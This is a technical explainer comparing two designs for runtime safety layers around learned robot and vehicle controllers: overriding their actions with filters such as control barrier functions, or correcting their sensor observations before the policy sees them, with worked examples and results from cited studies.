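# Correcting a learned policy's inputs versus overriding its outputs for runtime safety

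## The two places a runtime safety layer can act

A runtime safety layer is a mechanism that engineers add around a finished controller to prevent accidents while the machine is running. Many controllers in drones, cars and robot arms are now neural networks that learn their behaviour from practice in simulation or from recorded human demonstrations, instead of following hand-written rules. Such a controller can perform very well and still fail in conditions that its training did not cover. A safety layer leaves the network unchanged. It can replace the network's command before it reaches the motors, or it can change the sensor data before it reaches the network and let the resulting command through.

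Safety filters are usually defined as acting only on a policy's output. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), describes a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a system and modifies its intended action when that action could lead to a catastrophic failure. Changing the policy's input is less familiar, and the argument for it depends on a claim about what trained controllers are good at.

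### Policy, observation and the closed loop

In control engineering, the *state* is the set of variables sufficient to predict what happens next. For a car on a motorway, it includes the position and speed of the car and of the vehicles around it. An *action* is whatever the machine can set at each control cycle, such as throttle, brake and steering. A *policy* is the trained controller viewed as a function that takes an input and returns an action.

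No real machine has direct access to the state. It has only an *observation*, which is what its cameras, radar or satellite receiver deliver, often after another network has turned the raw images into a figure such as the distance to the car in front. Fog, a blocked signal or deliberate interference can make the observation differ from the true state. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that this difference alone can mislead a trained agent into worse actions, even though its rule for choosing actions has not changed.

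Actions alter the state, the altered state produces the next observation, and the policy acts again. Engineers call this circuit a *closed loop*. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write it out for a car that follows another car by camera. Let s be the true state, e the conditions (rain, darkness), h the perception system, π the policy and f the physics of the car and the road. One turn of the loop is then, in slightly adapted letters:

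next state = f(s, π(h(s, e)))

Errors accumulate in this loop. If a car misreads the gap to the vehicle ahead and holds its speed, it is closer to that vehicle at the next time step and has less time to react.

### The two designs, and a car that misreads a gap

Write o for the observation h(s, e). An *action override* executes

F(x, π(o))

where x is the safety layer's own estimate of the state. The function F takes that estimate and the action the policy has proposed, and returns either the same action or a different one. Papers also call this action filtering, a safety filter or a shield. Many versions of F judge danger with a control barrier function, a formula that scores how far a state is from danger and limits how fast that margin may shrink.

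*Observation correction*, which some papers call observation filtering, executes

π(C(o))

where C turns one observation into another of the same format. Whatever action the policy then returns goes to the motors unaltered.

The designs differ in *decision authority*, meaning which component chooses the action the machine executes. The policy always has this authority under observation correction, but an override gives it to the safety layer whenever F returns something other than the proposed action. This need not happen often. The ideal filter that Hsu and colleagues describe changes the action only when the proposed one would take the machine out of the largest set of states from which it can still stay safe.

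Suppose a car's policy brakes when the measured gap to the vehicle ahead is under 30 m and otherwise holds its speed. The car does need a gap of at least 30 m, but its sensor can overestimate the gap by up to 20 m. If the true gap is 25 m and the sensor reads 40 m, the policy will hold the car's speed unless a safety layer intervenes.

An override starts from the sensor reading of 40 m and subtracts the largest possible error to get an estimate of 20 m. Its own rule requires braking below 30 m, so it replaces the policy's proposed "hold" with "brake". Observation correction makes the same subtraction but gives the policy the 20 m estimate as if the sensor had measured it, and the policy then chooses to brake.

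With only two actions to choose from, the car does the same thing under either method. The methods would differ in a car that can brake in many ways. A policy trained extensively in traffic may slow down early, or allow for a lorry close behind. Observation correction preserves this learned behaviour, while the override brakes however its designer specified in F.

Both designs can make the car brake unnecessarily. If the sensor is working perfectly and the true gap is 45 m, the subtraction still gives 25 m and the car brakes. An override acts later in the chain but still depends on the sensor. If it had used the 40 m reading without the subtraction, it would have let the car hold its speed. Hsu and colleagues note that most filters in the literature assume a reliable estimate of the state, which modern robots often lack.

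### Bad information and bad decisions

In the reverse case, the sensor is exact but the policy is faulty. The safety layer can justifiably rely on every reading, but the policy brakes only when the gap is under 5 m. The true gap is again 25 m, the sensor reads 25 m, and the policy holds its speed.

Observation correction doesn't help when the policy fails to brake despite an accurate observation. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 25 m away and the policy's input is already 25 m. The correction C leaves that input unchanged, so C(25) = 25, and the car drives into the vehicle ahead. An override still works in this case because it also estimates the distance at 25 m and brakes under its own 30 m rule.

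Correcting the input addresses the first car's bad information but not the second car's bad decision. An override can in principle address either fault, provided that its own estimate and rule are sound.

The layer could still make the second car brake by reporting a false gap of 3 m. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) tested a similar approach on people. Its assistant altered what 12 participants saw on a screen in each of four tasks but left every decision to them. In a spacecraft-landing game, the assistant learned to show a tilt different from the real one, and people flew better, possibly because they tend to underestimate tilt. A false input can therefore offset a consistent bias in whoever reads it. But the assistant needed a model of that bias, which it built from each person's past mistakes. The method also assumes that people act near-optimally on what they believe,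 so it corrects their misreadings. If a policy reads 25 m correctly but responds badly, the layer would need a model of which false number produces which action, and it would then in effect be choosing the action itself.

Miao and colleagues explicitly base their guarantee on the corresponding assumption that the controller is safe when perception is perfect. They tested this assumption in a driving simulator, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With exact data from the simulator, the car finished all 54 safely. With the actual camera system, it safely finished only the nine in clear weather. Correcting the perceived state towards the riskiest possibility let the car safely finish 33 of the 45 scenarios it had failed, and those runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

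Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the correction itself, whose range of possible states sometimes left out the true one. On the same roads in the same weather, correction prevented all 15 of one controller's failures but only 6 of another's. This fits their explanation, since different controllers steer the car into different states, but it also shows that the result depends on which controller receives the corrected input. The controllers were conventional, hand-written ones, and the learned part of the system was the perception. The experiment therefore shows that input correction can work, but not that a *learned* policy can be trusted as much with corrected inputs.

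Both faults occur on real roads. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined crashes involving FSD, Tesla's driving software, in poor visibility. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The software had bad information in these crashes, but this kind of error would also be hard for a correcting layer to fix. In the same crashes, the system failed to detect that its view had degraded, or failed to warn the driver in time. A correcting layer that does not detect a sensor failure will not adjust the sensor's output.

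The opposite case occurred on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Better knowledge of the depth might have helped, so the decision was perhaps not the only fault, but the car had enough information to justify stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of such floods.

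### How far each design can reach

An override can command anything the machine is physically able to do. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, the filter is a function that maps a state and a proposed action to any action in the full available set. Its output doesn't depend on what the policy usually does, so it can command an emergency stop even if the policy has never made one.

Observation correction has a shorter reach, and a definition from research on attacks states it exactly. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, asked what an attacker can make a fixed policy do by tampering only with its inputs. Suppose the tampering replaces each state s with some other state C(s) no further than a distance ε away. The policy then behaves in s exactly as it would have behaved in C(s):

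new policy at s = π(C(s))

The permitted choices of C can produce only a subset of all possible policies, and that subset depends on π and ε. The mathematics is the same when someone changes the inputs to improve safety. If π never brakes on any input, no choice of C will make it brake.

How much this matters depends on the machine. If there are three actions (slow down, hold, speed up) and the policy uses each of them somewhere, no single action is out of reach. The correction is limited by ε and by the requirement that C(s) be a genuine estimate rather than a number picked for its effect. A robot arm with several joints is different, because its policy would produce almost none of the possible combinations of joint movements.

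Most of those combinations are useless or harmful, so the limit is also a safeguard. Research on improving robot policies without retraining them shows both the limit and its benefit. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) froze robot-arm policies trained on demonstrations and learned small changes to an internal summary of the observation. The average success rate on four physical tasks rose by 33.7 percentage points. They changed the summary because corrections added directly to motor commands can make a robot's movements jerky unless something smooths them. They also note that steering can repair the selection, timing and combination of movements, but only if training has already supplied the movements a task needs.

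*LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose the random noise that a frozen policy turns into an action. This raised the average success rate by 26.2 percentage points over ten pairings of a large model with a task. One large model stopped working when the noise was scaled up or down by more than 5%, while another tolerated noise from 10% to 120% of its usual size. An altered input preserves learned behaviour only while it resembles what the policy met in training, and the tolerance can be very narrow. LoRN is not a safety layer and does not edit the observation, so its results are evidence of how much a changed input can affect behaviour, not of whether it prevents accidents.

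### The claim to be tested

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared the two designs on simulated drones. They conclude that, in general, a safety layer should correct the inputs of a policy that has learned safe behaviour rather than override its outputs. They reason that such a policy has practised whole sequences of moves over millions of encounters, while a typical hand-written override checks little beyond the next instant, so replacing one move can spoil the sequence. They concede that an override can come with a proof of safety that does not depend on the policy, while a policy with corrected inputs has no such proof of its own.

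The principle applies only if the policy has learned safe behaviour, and this condition could make it impossible to refute. After any crash, a defender could say that the policy had not learned safe behaviour. Experimenters therefore have to establish competence beforehand on accurate inputs, as Miao and colleagues did with their 54 runs on exact data.

Once the policy is known to be competent, the best evidence for correcting its inputs rather than overriding its outputs would be fewer accidents with correction in trials where both layers face the same sensor faults and start from the same estimate of the danger. The advantage should also hold against a better override, one that looks several steps ahead or that the policy has trained with. If it disappears, the first override did worse because its rule was crude, not because overriding is inherently worse. Crashes that follow an override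 in situations the policy would have handled by itself would also support correcting inputs.

A competent policy that became less safe with corrected inputs would be evidence against the claim, whether because the inputs were unlike anything in its training or because they indicated danger where there was none. An override that did equally well from the same estimate would also weaken the claim, since it might allow a proof of safety without causing more accidents. A case like the flooded road is not evidence either way, because the car had the relevant information and drove on, so the claim's condition was not met. An engineer who expects many such cases needs an override, no matter how well policies perform when they have the right information.

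## How an action override works

To override an action, a safety layer must check it before the machine carries it out and have a replacement ready. Hsu and colleagues divide this work among three components. The *monitor* checks whether the proposed action is safe. The *fallback* is a controller designed only to keep the machine safe, even if the task fails. The *intervention rule* determines what happens when an action fails the check. It can hand control to the fallback or change the proposed action just enough to pass.

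Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a student pilot fainted over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system detected the imminent crash (the monitor) and replaced the pilot's commands (the intervention rule) with a prepared recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up (the fallback). The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller was a human, but the same arrangement works with a neural network because the safety layer needs only the state and the command.

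In Hsu and colleagues' definition, the monitor passes an action only if the fallback could keep the machine safe indefinitely from wherever that action leads. Whenever the fallback's own action would pass, the intervention rule must execute an action that passes. If the machine starts in a state where the fallback's action passes, each executed action therefore leads to a state from which the fallback could still keep it safe. The machine stays safe under any policy, even if it never uses the fallback.

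### The least-restrictive filter

A crash can become unavoidable well before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. Control engineers therefore work with a *safe set*, a set of states that contains no failures and in which the machine always has an action that keeps it within the set.

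Some safe sets are of little use. A robot standing still and clear of obstacles is in one, and it can stay there by never moving. The largest safe set contains every state from which the machine is able to stay safe for ever. A filter based on this set can be as permissive as safety allows:

F(s, a) = a, if a keeps the next state in the largest safe set

F(s, a) = another action that does so, otherwise

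This is the *least-restrictive filter*. Hsu and colleagues prove that, with this filter in place, the best policy designed only for the task performs as well as the best policy that has to meet the safety requirement by itself. Engineers could then design the policy and the filter separately. But the result applies only to the best possible policies, and the best policy for a filtered machine already allows for the filter's interventions. If engineers train a policy without the filter and add it afterwards, the result guarantees that the machine will stay safe, but not that it will do its task well.

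### Ways to build a filter

*Reachability analysis* computes the largest safe set directly. Let l(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest failure, with a negative value inside the failure region, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine takes action a. The method looks for a function V that satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the machine's smallest future distance from failure if it starts in state s and acts as cautiously as possible. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 make up the largest safe set, and the action that maximises V is the fallback. To allow for wind or errors in the model, engineers can compute V assuming the worst disturbance at every moment.

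Engineers usually find V by calculating it at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, needed about 159 million grid points for a simulated car with only five variables. They put the practical limit at about six variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but engineers must verify the approximation separately to keep the guarantee.

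Checking a single escape route takes less computation. The safety layer simulates the proposed action for one step and a simple *backup controller* from then on. If the backup reaches a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still, within a fixed number of steps, the layer allows the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, call a state that passes this test recoverable. They use a linear controller as the backup because engineers can verify it far more easily than a neural network. A less capable backup, such as one that takes a long time to stop, makes the layer reject actions that a better one would have allowed.

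This kind of switching, also called the Simplex architecture, needs little computing power if engineers work out the switching conditions in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends it for real-time systems with limited resources.

A *predictive filter* computes a new plan at every control cycle. The plan covers several steps, avoids all failures, and ends in a known safe set, and its first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The machine executes that first action, and then the filter plans again. If the filter cannot find a new plan, the machine can follow the rest of the old one. Planning can take a lot of computation, especially for machines with many joints or complicated surroundings.

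An action override is usually called *shielding* when the machine has a finite list of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. It can come after the policy and replace an unsafe choice, or come before the policy and supply a list of safe actions from which the policy chooses.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains how to compute the list, using the example of a drone that moves between the squares of a grid while the wind pushes it off course. The method treats the wind as an opponent in a game. The algorithm starts with the squares that contain buildings. It then marks as dangerous every square where, whichever way the drone moves, the wind could push it into a building. Next it marks the squares from which the wind could force the drone into a dangerous square, and it repeats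 this step until there are no more squares to mark. The remaining squares are the safe set, and the shield permits only moves that are certain to keep the drone within it.

If no such move exists, no shield exists either, and the designer has to relax the requirement. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the machine could still keep the chance of an accident below some threshold over a set number of steps. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that because the shield evaluates each step separately, a policy can repeatedly take acceptable risks until the total risk exceeds the threshold.

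### The barrier method

A *control barrier function* replaces the search through future states with a test of the next step alone. The designer chooses a function h that measures the safety margin. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it, so the safe set is

{ s : h(s) ≥ 0 }

In the discrete-time form that Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, use, the safety layer permits an action only if

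h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The number γ is the largest fraction of the current margin that the machine may use up in one step. If γ is 0.2, each step must leave at least 80% of the margin that existed before it.

The permitted actions in state s are then

K(s) = { a : h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s) }

and the layer executes the member of K(s) closest to what the policy proposed. If the proposal is itself in K(s), it goes through unchanged. With a short list of actions, the layer can simply test each one. With continuous actions such as steering angles, it minimises the squared difference between the executed and the proposed action. For many machines this is a type of problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

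The proof that the machine stays safe is short. Suppose it starts in the safe set, so h(s₀) ≥ 0. If h is not negative at step k, then (1 − γ) h(s_k) is not negative either, because 1 − γ is at least zero. The condition puts h at step k + 1 at or above that value, so it is not negative there. By induction h never becomes negative. Applying the condition k times gives a more exact result, which also appears in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025):

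h(s_k) ≥ (1 − γ)^k h(s₀) ≥ 0

The machine can keep approaching the boundary but can't cross it.

### Three values of γ

Consider again the car that must stay at least 30 m behind the vehicle ahead. That vehicle has now stopped 70 m in front of it. Let h be the gap minus 30, so h is 40 at the start. Once a second the safety layer sets a speed of v metres per second, which reduces the gap by v metres before the next decision. The barrier condition becomes h − v ≥ (1 − γ)h, or

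v ≤ γh

The car is travelling at 12 m/s, and its policy proposes 12 m/s every time.

| Second | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h = 40, limit 8, speed 8 | h = 40, limit 20, speed 12 | h = 40, limit 40, speed 12 |
| 2 | h = 32, limit 6.4, speed 6.4 | h = 28, limit 14, speed 12 | h = 28, limit 28, speed 12 |
| 3 | h = 25.6, limit 5.1, speed 5.1 | h = 16, limit 8, speed 8 | h = 16, limit 16, speed 12 |
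| 4 | h = 20.5, limit 4.1, speed 4.1 | h = 8, limit 4, speed 4 | h = 4, limit 4, speed 4 |

With γ = 0.2, the layer intervenes immediately, when the car is 70 m away. With γ = 0.5, it starts intervening after two seconds and slows the car in stages. With γ = 1, it does not intervene until the fourth second, when it must cut the speed from 12 to 4 m/s in a single step.

A smaller γ is therefore more cautious, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also notes. Zongo and Wei use the same condition in their drone study but associate a larger γ with stronger safety margins. In their formula, however, a larger γ lets the margin shrink faster.

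### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if the safety layer receives the true state. Suppose the sensor in the example reads 70 m when the true gap is 50 m, and γ is 0.5. The layer computes h as 40 when it is really 20. It permits 12 m/s in the first second and again in the next, and the car ends up 26 m from the stopped vehicle. Both steps satisfy the condition when it is computed from the sensor readings. Subtracting the largest possible error first, as in the earlier example, would have avoided this.

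The motion model f must also be correct. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. If a wet road lets the example car slow by only 3 m/s each second, the layer with γ = 0.5 will still command 8 m/s in the third second, but the car will travel at 9 m/s. Its speed exceeds the commanded speed by more over the next two seconds, and it comes within 28 m of the stopped vehicle. The proof also covers only the moments when the layer checks the state, so a fast machine needs frequent checks or an extra margin for the time between them.

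Finally, K(s) must contain at least one action in every safe state. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 6 m/s each second, the layer with γ = 1 has no permitted action in the fourth second. The car would have to slow to 4 m/s, but the brakes can only bring it down to 6 m/s, and the gap falls to 28 m. With γ = 0.5, the layer never has to cut the speed by more than half in one second, which these brakes can manage from 12 m/s. Another remedy is to include the braking distance in h, so that a fast car counts as closer to danger than a slow one at the same gap. When no action meets the condition, Zongo and Wei's filter chooses the one that violates it least, which may be sensible, but the proof no longer applies.

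This last assumption is hard to satisfy for realistic machines. Wang and colleagues raced a simulated car around a track 100 times with each of several filters. Two standard methods for constructing h assume that steering and acceleration have no limits. Filters based on them completed 68 and 86 of the 100 runs without a collision, while a filter based on the largest safe set completed all 100. The first method also ignored the car's permitted range of speeds, and the second combined several constraints in a way that doesn't always produce a valid barrier. Both methods produced formulas that looked like control barrier functions but lacked the property that the proof needs.

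The same races showed that a more permissive filter does not always let the car make more progress. One filter, based on a neural network, wrongly classed many safe states as unsafe, with an error rate of 37%. Its car still passed about 90 markers along the track on average, against 80 for the car with the largest safe set, and had no collisions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger set would be more useful to a racing policy that drives closer to the car's limits, which would mean that how much an override reduces performance depends partly on the policy it overrides.

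Choosing the nearest permitted action makes the smallest correction now but can lead to larger ones later. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much correction would follow each action, and used the estimate to choose among the permitted actions. In simulated flights around two obstacles from 100 starting points, their filter needed about half as much total correction as the ordinary barrier filter. Both filters enforced the same safety condition, so the gain was less interference with the controller, not more safety. The controller was a simple formula, not a trained policy. Still, the experiment shows that part of the disruption an override causes can come from minimizing only the current correction, which designers can change while keeping the override.

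### An undertrained policy at the edge of the road

Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, tested an override on a driving policy they had deliberately undertrained. The policy controlled a simulated model car, 16 cm long, on four road layouts: a laboratory test track, a German motorway interchange, an urban junction and an invented junction with winding lanes. They ran five 30-second simulations on each layout. Whenever the car hit the edge of the road, the simulation reset it to a random position.

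There were no collisions with the filter. Without it, the policy caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per run on the four layouts, or 364 in total over ten minutes of driving.

Xu and colleagues used the barrier method. They covered the car's outline with three circles and used each circle's margin to the left and right edges of the road as a barrier function, for six in total. At each step the filter calculated the acceleration and steering closest to the policy's own that satisfied all six conditions. It penalised changes in acceleration much more heavily than changes in steering, so it tended to steer the car away from the edge rather than slow it down. The whole calculation took less than 25 milliseconds.

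The conditions suited the proof well. The simulator supplied the state, and the car could accelerate or brake at up to 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity, so the filter could easily find a permitted action. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if the road suddenly narrowed, there could be no permitted action. They measured collisions and computing time but not how well the car followed its route. The result shows that, if the assumptions hold, an override can prevent one specific kind of accident almost regardless of what the policy proposes.

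An override suits a weak policy for two reasons. First, the safety proof does not depend on the policy. Goodall and Belardinelli make the same point about their backup controller, which protects the machine even if the policy is an arbitrary neural network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can replace or retrain the main controller without verifying the safety layer again. Second, a weak policy can act unsafely even when its observations are correct. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the policy hit the road edges without any sensor fault to explain it, so a layer that corrected the observation would have had nothing to correct.

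The second reason is that an override discards whatever was good about the action it replaces, so the case for overriding is strongest when the policy is least competent. Little is lost by overriding an undertrained policy that is steering towards the edge of the road. Zongo and Wei argue that replacing one move of a competent policy can spoil a practised sequence, and the override may also take the machine into states that the policy has never encountered.

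Even then, an override protects only against the failures its designer wrote into h. Xu and colleagues' filter ignored other vehicles, so in traffic it would have kept the undertrained policy on the road but would not have stopped it from hitting another car. Hobbs and colleagues say that a safety layer should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace that confidence.

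## How observations are corrected before the policy sees them

The designer of a layer that corrects observations first has to decide what the corrected observation should contain. The obvious choice is the true state, but researchers have also tried three others.

Take the car whose sensor reads a gap of 40 m when the true gap is 25 m. One option is to *recover the true state*, for example by working out from earlier readings that the gap must be about 25 m. Another is to be *deliberately pessimistic* and report the smallest possible gap, 20 m, as the correction in the earlier example did. Miao and colleagues corrected their car's perception in this way, and Zongo and Wei do the same with the positions of nearby aircraft. (Related methods enlarge obstacles by a calibrated margin or, in the case of a reference governor, change the target that a controller steers towards.)

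A policy that works directly from a camera image can also go wrong because of something in the picture that is irrelevant to the gap, such as a billboard. The layer can *remove irrelevant content* and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The last option is to *induce a correct belief* in a biased reader by showing something false, as Reddy and colleagues did in their landing game.

These aims can require different inputs at the same moment. If the true gap is 25 m, the best number to report might be 25 m to someone who reads it accurately, 20 m in a cautious design, and 15 m to a remote driver who mentally adds 10 m to every gap on the screen.

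### Recovering the true state

Recovery usually leaves some error. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how much that error can cost. Let o be a corrupted observation within a distance ε of the true state s. For a finished policy, their result becomes

loss of reward ≤ ζ × largest value of ‖s − C(o)‖

Reward is the score that training maximises, and the loss is measured against the same policy with perfect observations. The constant ζ is larger for a policy whose actions change sharply when its input changes slightly. Halving the largest recovery error halves the limit on the loss. The proof assumes a maximum rate at which the policy's actions change with its input. The limit applies to lost reward, so it limits accidents only if the reward penalises them.

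Luu and colleagues point out that engineers can also shrink the distance by rounding every input, so that a true speed of 12.1 m/s and a corrupted reading of 12.3 m/s both become 12. This doesn't work if the error crosses a rounding boundary. The policy also has to train on rounded inputs, so the method doesn't suit a controller that is already trained.

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, built a recovery layer for policies that had already been trained. They tested it on ten policies that controlled five kinds of simulated walking and running robots. Each observation contained 11 to 376 numbers, which an attacker could alter slightly to make the robot fall.

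The layer contains two networks. The *detector* learns to compress sequences of normal observations and then reconstruct them. It trains only on normal data, so it reconstructs corrupted observations badly. The *denoiser* learns to turn a corrupted observation back into the original. If det(o) and den(o) are their outputs, the correction is

C(o) = o, if no number in o differs from det(o) by more than a threshold

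C(o) = den(o), otherwise

Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser on recordings of normal runs, adding the attacks afterwards, so they could collect the data without making a robot fall. They could also train it to keep the policy's actions steady under attack without changing the policy. This is sensible because an error in the recovered observation matters only if it changes what the policy does.

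One policy for a humanoid robot earned a reward of 585 without the layer and 5,130 with it under the attack that Xiong and colleagues call optimal. It earned 5,438 with the layer and no attack. The recovery was less complete for a four-legged robot, whose policy earned 5,538 in normal conditions but only 1,042 under its worst attack, even with the layer.

When observations were not corrupted, the policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward, because the layer passes on the original observation unless the detector finds an anomaly. The detector missed fewer than 4% of the corrupted observations. An attacker who knew about the layer could reduce the protected reward by up to a further 28%. In many cases, though, this attacker did worse, perhaps because it had to evade the detector and mislead the policy at the same time.

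Miao and colleagues had corrected the inputs of hand-written controllers. These results show that learned policies can also do much of their normal work on reconstructed inputs. The results do not show how well the layer would handle fog or a blocked signal, because every fault in the tests came from an attack and the denoiser was trained on attacks.

### Choosing among possible states

Images need a more powerful denoiser. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, used a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by starting from noise and removing it gradually. They trained it on frames from normal play of the video games Pong and Freeway. In a process called *purification*, the layer adds a little noise to a corrupted frame and then runs the denoising steps. The model has only learned to produce normal frames,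 so it returns a normal frame that resembles the corrupted one.

The process is partly random, so repeating it gives a set M of candidate frames. Sun and Zheng then choose the action with the best worst case:

action = the a that maximises the minimum of Q(m, a) over all m in M

Q(m, a) is the estimated total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state m. Suppose the car's set M contains two gaps, 20 m and 45 m. Braking loses 1 point at either gap. Holding the speed loses nothing at 45 m but 100 points at 20 m. The worst result is −1 for braking and −100 for holding, so the car brakes.

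Here, giving the policy the most dangerous state would lead to the same action, because a shorter gap is worse whatever the car does. That method can fail when the most dangerous state depends on the action. Suppose an obstacle is at either the left or the right edge of a lane, and the car could pass it safely by staying in the middle. A policy that receives only one of these positions may swerve toward the other, where the obstacle might actually be. Comparing each action across both possibilities would keep the car in the middle. But this comparison replaces the policy's usual way of choosing actions, and Sun and Zheng also retrained their networks with it, so their full system does more than correct an input.

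Sun and Zheng tested purification and pessimistic choice separately in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. An ordinary trained policy scored 21 in normal play and −21 under the strongest attack, while the full system scored 19.3 under that attack. The same ordinary policy, unchanged but given a single purified frame each time, scored 18.8. Pessimistic choice without purification scored −21. Nearly all the benefit in Pong therefore came from correcting the input.

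The results were different in a simpler game in which an agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Under a strong attack, the full system averaged 176 points, recovery alone 46, and pessimism alone −71. The attack in this game often replaces the agent's true state with another valid one, leaving no visible noise to remove. A single recovered state can easily be wrong, so it helps to choose an action that is acceptable in several possible states.

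For this game, Sun and Zheng used earlier observations to narrow down the possible states. The same principle works for the car. Its sensor can overestimate the gap by up to 20 m, so a reading of 60 m means the true gap is between 40 and 60 m. If the gap closes by 5 m over the next second, it must be between 35 and 55 m. Suppose the next reading is 40 m, which by itself would allow a gap of 20 to 40 m. Only gaps between 35 and 40 m fit both readings. The pessimistic estimate is now 35 m instead of 20 m, so a car that needs 30 m doesn't have to brake. The game has too many possible states for an exact calculation, so Sun and Zheng trained a network to produce a set of likely ones.

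Making the system robust to attacks reduced its performance somewhat when there was no attack. In Freeway without an attack, the ordinary policy scored 34 and the full system scored 28.8. The full system also ran slowly, but a faster diffusion model reduced the delay and raised the score without an attack to 31.2.

Sun, Liu and colleagues later found in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that defences of this kind had looked strong largely because earlier tests rarely changed the meaning of an image. A denoiser returns a realistic image, which helps little if the false image is already realistic.

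### Removing what the task does not need

An accurate image can also mislead a policy. Many robot arms now run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and return movements. Engineers train them on internet data and recorded robot demonstrations. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (Liu, You et al., 2026) measured how these models are affected by changes to a simulated scene that leave the task the same. Clutter around the edge of the work area cut one model's success rate from 98% to 65%, and a band of visual noise at the margin cut it from 97% to 51%.

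*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA (short for "bring your own" vision-language-action model), a method that removes such distractions from the image only where they affect the policy. It works without retraining the policy or accessing its parameters.

At the start of a task, BYOVLA sends the first camera image and the instruction to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which lists the objects and backgrounds that the task does not involve. A separate model finds the pixels that belong to each of them. BYOVLA then tests the regions one at a time. It blurs an object, or adds noise to a background, and runs the policy on both the original and the altered image. For a region r, it calculates

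Δ(o, r) = average of ‖a − ã‖

where a is the hand movement that the policy plans for the original image and ã is the one it plans for the altered image. The average covers every step of the plan. If the policy generates its plans partly at random, it also covers several samples.

BYOVLA edits the region only if Δ reaches a threshold, which was 2 mm for objects and 1 mm for backgrounds. It paints over an object as if the object had never been there. It gives a background a random neutral colour, repeats the test, and tries another colour if the policy is still sensitive to the region. Hancock and colleagues took their starting thresholds from recorded robot data, then adjusted the object threshold after a few trials in their test kitchen.

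The BYOVLA experiments used a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The first policy tested was Octo, a model with 93 million parameters, and the task was to put a carrot on a yellow plate. Octo succeeded in 67% of trials with no other objects present. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a doughnut reduced its success rate by 40%, which appears to mean percentage points. With BYOVLA, the success rate returned to 67%. When the tiles behind the scene changed colour instead, BYOVLA raised the success rate by about 25%.

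Hancock and colleagues also tried removing every irrelevant object, whether or not the policy was sensitive to it, but this did not bring Octo back to 67%. They suggest that Octo's training images were full of stray objects, so removing them all made the kitchen look less like the training data and harder for the policy to handle. Painting over objects also leaves small visual flaws, which add up with more edits.

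The second policy, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, had to put an aubergine in a pot. It always succeeded in a clear scene, but distractions reduced its success rate by 40%. BYOVLA raised the rate by 20 to 25%, but removing every irrelevant object did about as well. Each method had only 15 trials, so the gain is three or four extra successes. The case for selective editing therefore depends mainly on Octo, which had 30 trials per method with the added objects. GPT-4o also missed some objects in the more crowded OpenVLA scene, which newer models would probably do less often.

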